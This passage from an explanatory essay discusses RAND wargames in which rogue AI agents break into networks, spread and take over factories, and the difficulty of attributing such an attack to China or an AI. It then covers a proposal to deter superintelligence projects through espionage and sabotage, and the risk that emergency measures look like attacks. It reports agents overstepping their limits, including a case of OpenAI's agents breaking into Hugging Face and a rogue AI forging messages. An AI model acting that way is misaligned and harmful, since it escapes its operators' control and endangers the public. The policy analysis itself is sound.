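| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
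| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Needed as a partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. If officials wrongly blamed China, they would risk a war and lose a partner they needed to contain the agents. If they wrongly blamed a rogue AI, they might share information about their defences with the attacker.

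The players also identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of important infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These would give investigators more time. But when the players feared more attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive action despite their uncertainty.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that China is responsible, and suppose that a rogue AI is the only other possibility. Mobilising against China by mistake costs 100 units, and cooperating with it by mistake costs 40. Taking only the measures that suit both cases, and waiting for better evidence, costs 10. The expected costs are then:

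- 100 × (1 − *p*) for mobilising
- 40 × *p* for cooperating
- 10 for waiting

Waiting is best whenever *p* is between 25% and 90%. If the attack is spreading quickly and the loss from waiting is 20, the range shrinks to between 50% and 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the players put so much value on identifying the attacker quickly. Faster analysis reduces the loss from waiting, so officials are less likely to have to act on a guess.

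The exercise may have made this too easy by giving the players a definite answer after a week. About a week after the break-in ended, Hugging Face also learned whose agents had attacked it, but only because OpenAI got in touch. A government accused of a real attack would probably deny it, and one that had launched an attack could blame a rogue AI.

Many players doubted that the United States could respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. They did not know which systems the country could switch off separately, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. In two of the runs, some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

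### What the two kinds of game can show

Lin-Greenberg changed one fact between otherwise identical games, so he could compare the teams' decisions directly. RAND gave all its groups the same story and changed several things between the two halves. In the second half, players learned both who was responsible and that the agents had spread and were taking over factories. The RAND exercise is so good evidence of how officials might reason and what they would find missing, but weaker evidence of how much the attacker's identity changes their decisions.

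RAND could test this by telling some groups that China was probably responsible and others that a rogue AI was, while keeping the damage the same. It already plans further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly.

Neither game can show how likely a war is. The players knew that nobody would die, which may have made them more willing to take risks. There was also no opposing team, so no Chinese official could misunderstand an American move and no AI could adapt to a shutdown. A game can show that a dangerous decision is plausible, but a decision that no team makes in four runs could still happen in a real crisis.

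### Deterrence by sabotage

RAND's players faced an AI that nobody controlled. A government might also want to stop an AI project that a rival controls and refuses to abandon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain such projects. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

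Their argument starts with a country trying to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The country could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or it could keep control and might be able to dominate its rivals. Either prospect gives the rivals a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. If every country expects this, none should try to race ahead.

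Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. They believe that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Espionage against the developers and their facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly making a training run produce a worse model.
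3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could do enough damage. The strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that physical attacks are possible, but they happened during a war that had already begun, so they don't show whether such an attack would start one.

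The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to be fairly easy, and they argue that the threat would give countries leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a project complied, without revealing its secrets, but they call this idea speculative. Spies could also misunderstand what they find, since even OpenAI's staff initially misjudged what its agents were doing.

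Countries would also need to know what triggers an attack. A nuclear launch is a clear event, but AI can improve a little each month, and the same data centre can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to distinguish destabilising projects from everyday services. They are especially concerned about AI that does AI research without human involvement. That could serve as a red line, but a company that gradually automates its research might cross it without anyone being able to say when. The paper lists defining such thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution.

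Spreading a project over many sites would make it harder to stop. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each of ten data centres, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On average, though, only two would survive, and training might take five times as long. Sabotage is therefore more useful for delaying a project than for destroying every copy of a finished model.

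Hendrycks and colleagues reply that advanced AI still depends mainly on large data centres, which are hard to protect and could take three to five times as long to build underground. This reply is convincing for projects that need huge amounts of computing power, but it will become less convincing if developers learn to manage with less. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI inspections could help in that case.

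Misreading the other side's actions seems to be the hardest problem to solve. The proposal depends on each side knowing in advance what the other will do, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that countries explain their escalation ladders clearly and build data centres far from cities. But they also favour covert sabotage, because training runs often go wrong anyway and an attack is hard to recognise. A developer that doesn't recognise the sabotage won't be deterred by it. It may also blame an ordinary failure on sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

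The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a weakness. A nuclear power that can survive an attack can risk waiting, because it could still retaliate. A country that fears a rival's superintelligence may think waiting would leave it unable to respond, which gives it a reason to attack early, while the evidence is still poor.

### When a defence looks like an attack

In all four RAND exercises, the players wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, doubts that a nuclear pulse is a workable option, partly because other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack on them.

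Another nuclear power might detect missile launches followed by nuclear explosions in space, then lose some of its own communications and radar. A surprise attack could begin the same way, because disabling an opponent's warning systems would help the missiles that followed. That country's leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own weapons. The only explanation would come from the government that had fired, and the electromagnetic pulse might prevent its message from arriving. If the message did arrive, the leaders could suspect that the rogue AI had forged it.

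Less destructive measures could cause similar confusion. An American AI that hunted rogue agents on computers around the world would have to break into Chinese and Russian systems, possibly including military ones. Those governments could see an American cyberattack in progress and could not easily check its purpose. The police who removed Emotet from infected computers had less of this problem because several countries planned the operation together.

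Prior notice would help, but only if it reached the right people. Norway notified Russia and other countries weeks before it launched a research rocket in January 1995. The message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin before the Russians concluded that the rocket was not heading for them.

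A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required at least 24 hours' notice of certain missile launches. That is reasonable for a test but might be too long to wait during an AI emergency. Giving notice could also warn the AI if it could read the message.

Players in all four exercises wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. In one run, they warned that ordinary communications might be compromised, so governments would need a secure alternative. Through the channel, a government could share evidence of the rogue agents so that others could look for the same agents on their own networks. Each country could then agree to shut down the affected systems on its own territory, which would avoid much of the danger of one country acting alone.

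A communication channel between governments would be more useful for narrow measures, such as disconnecting a data centre that serves customers in several countries, than for a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Governments could practise with small incidents like this and check that a warning from one country's AI specialists reaches the military officers in another country who watch for attacks. Even the best channel would not make a nuclear pulse acceptable to a country whose power grid it would destroy.
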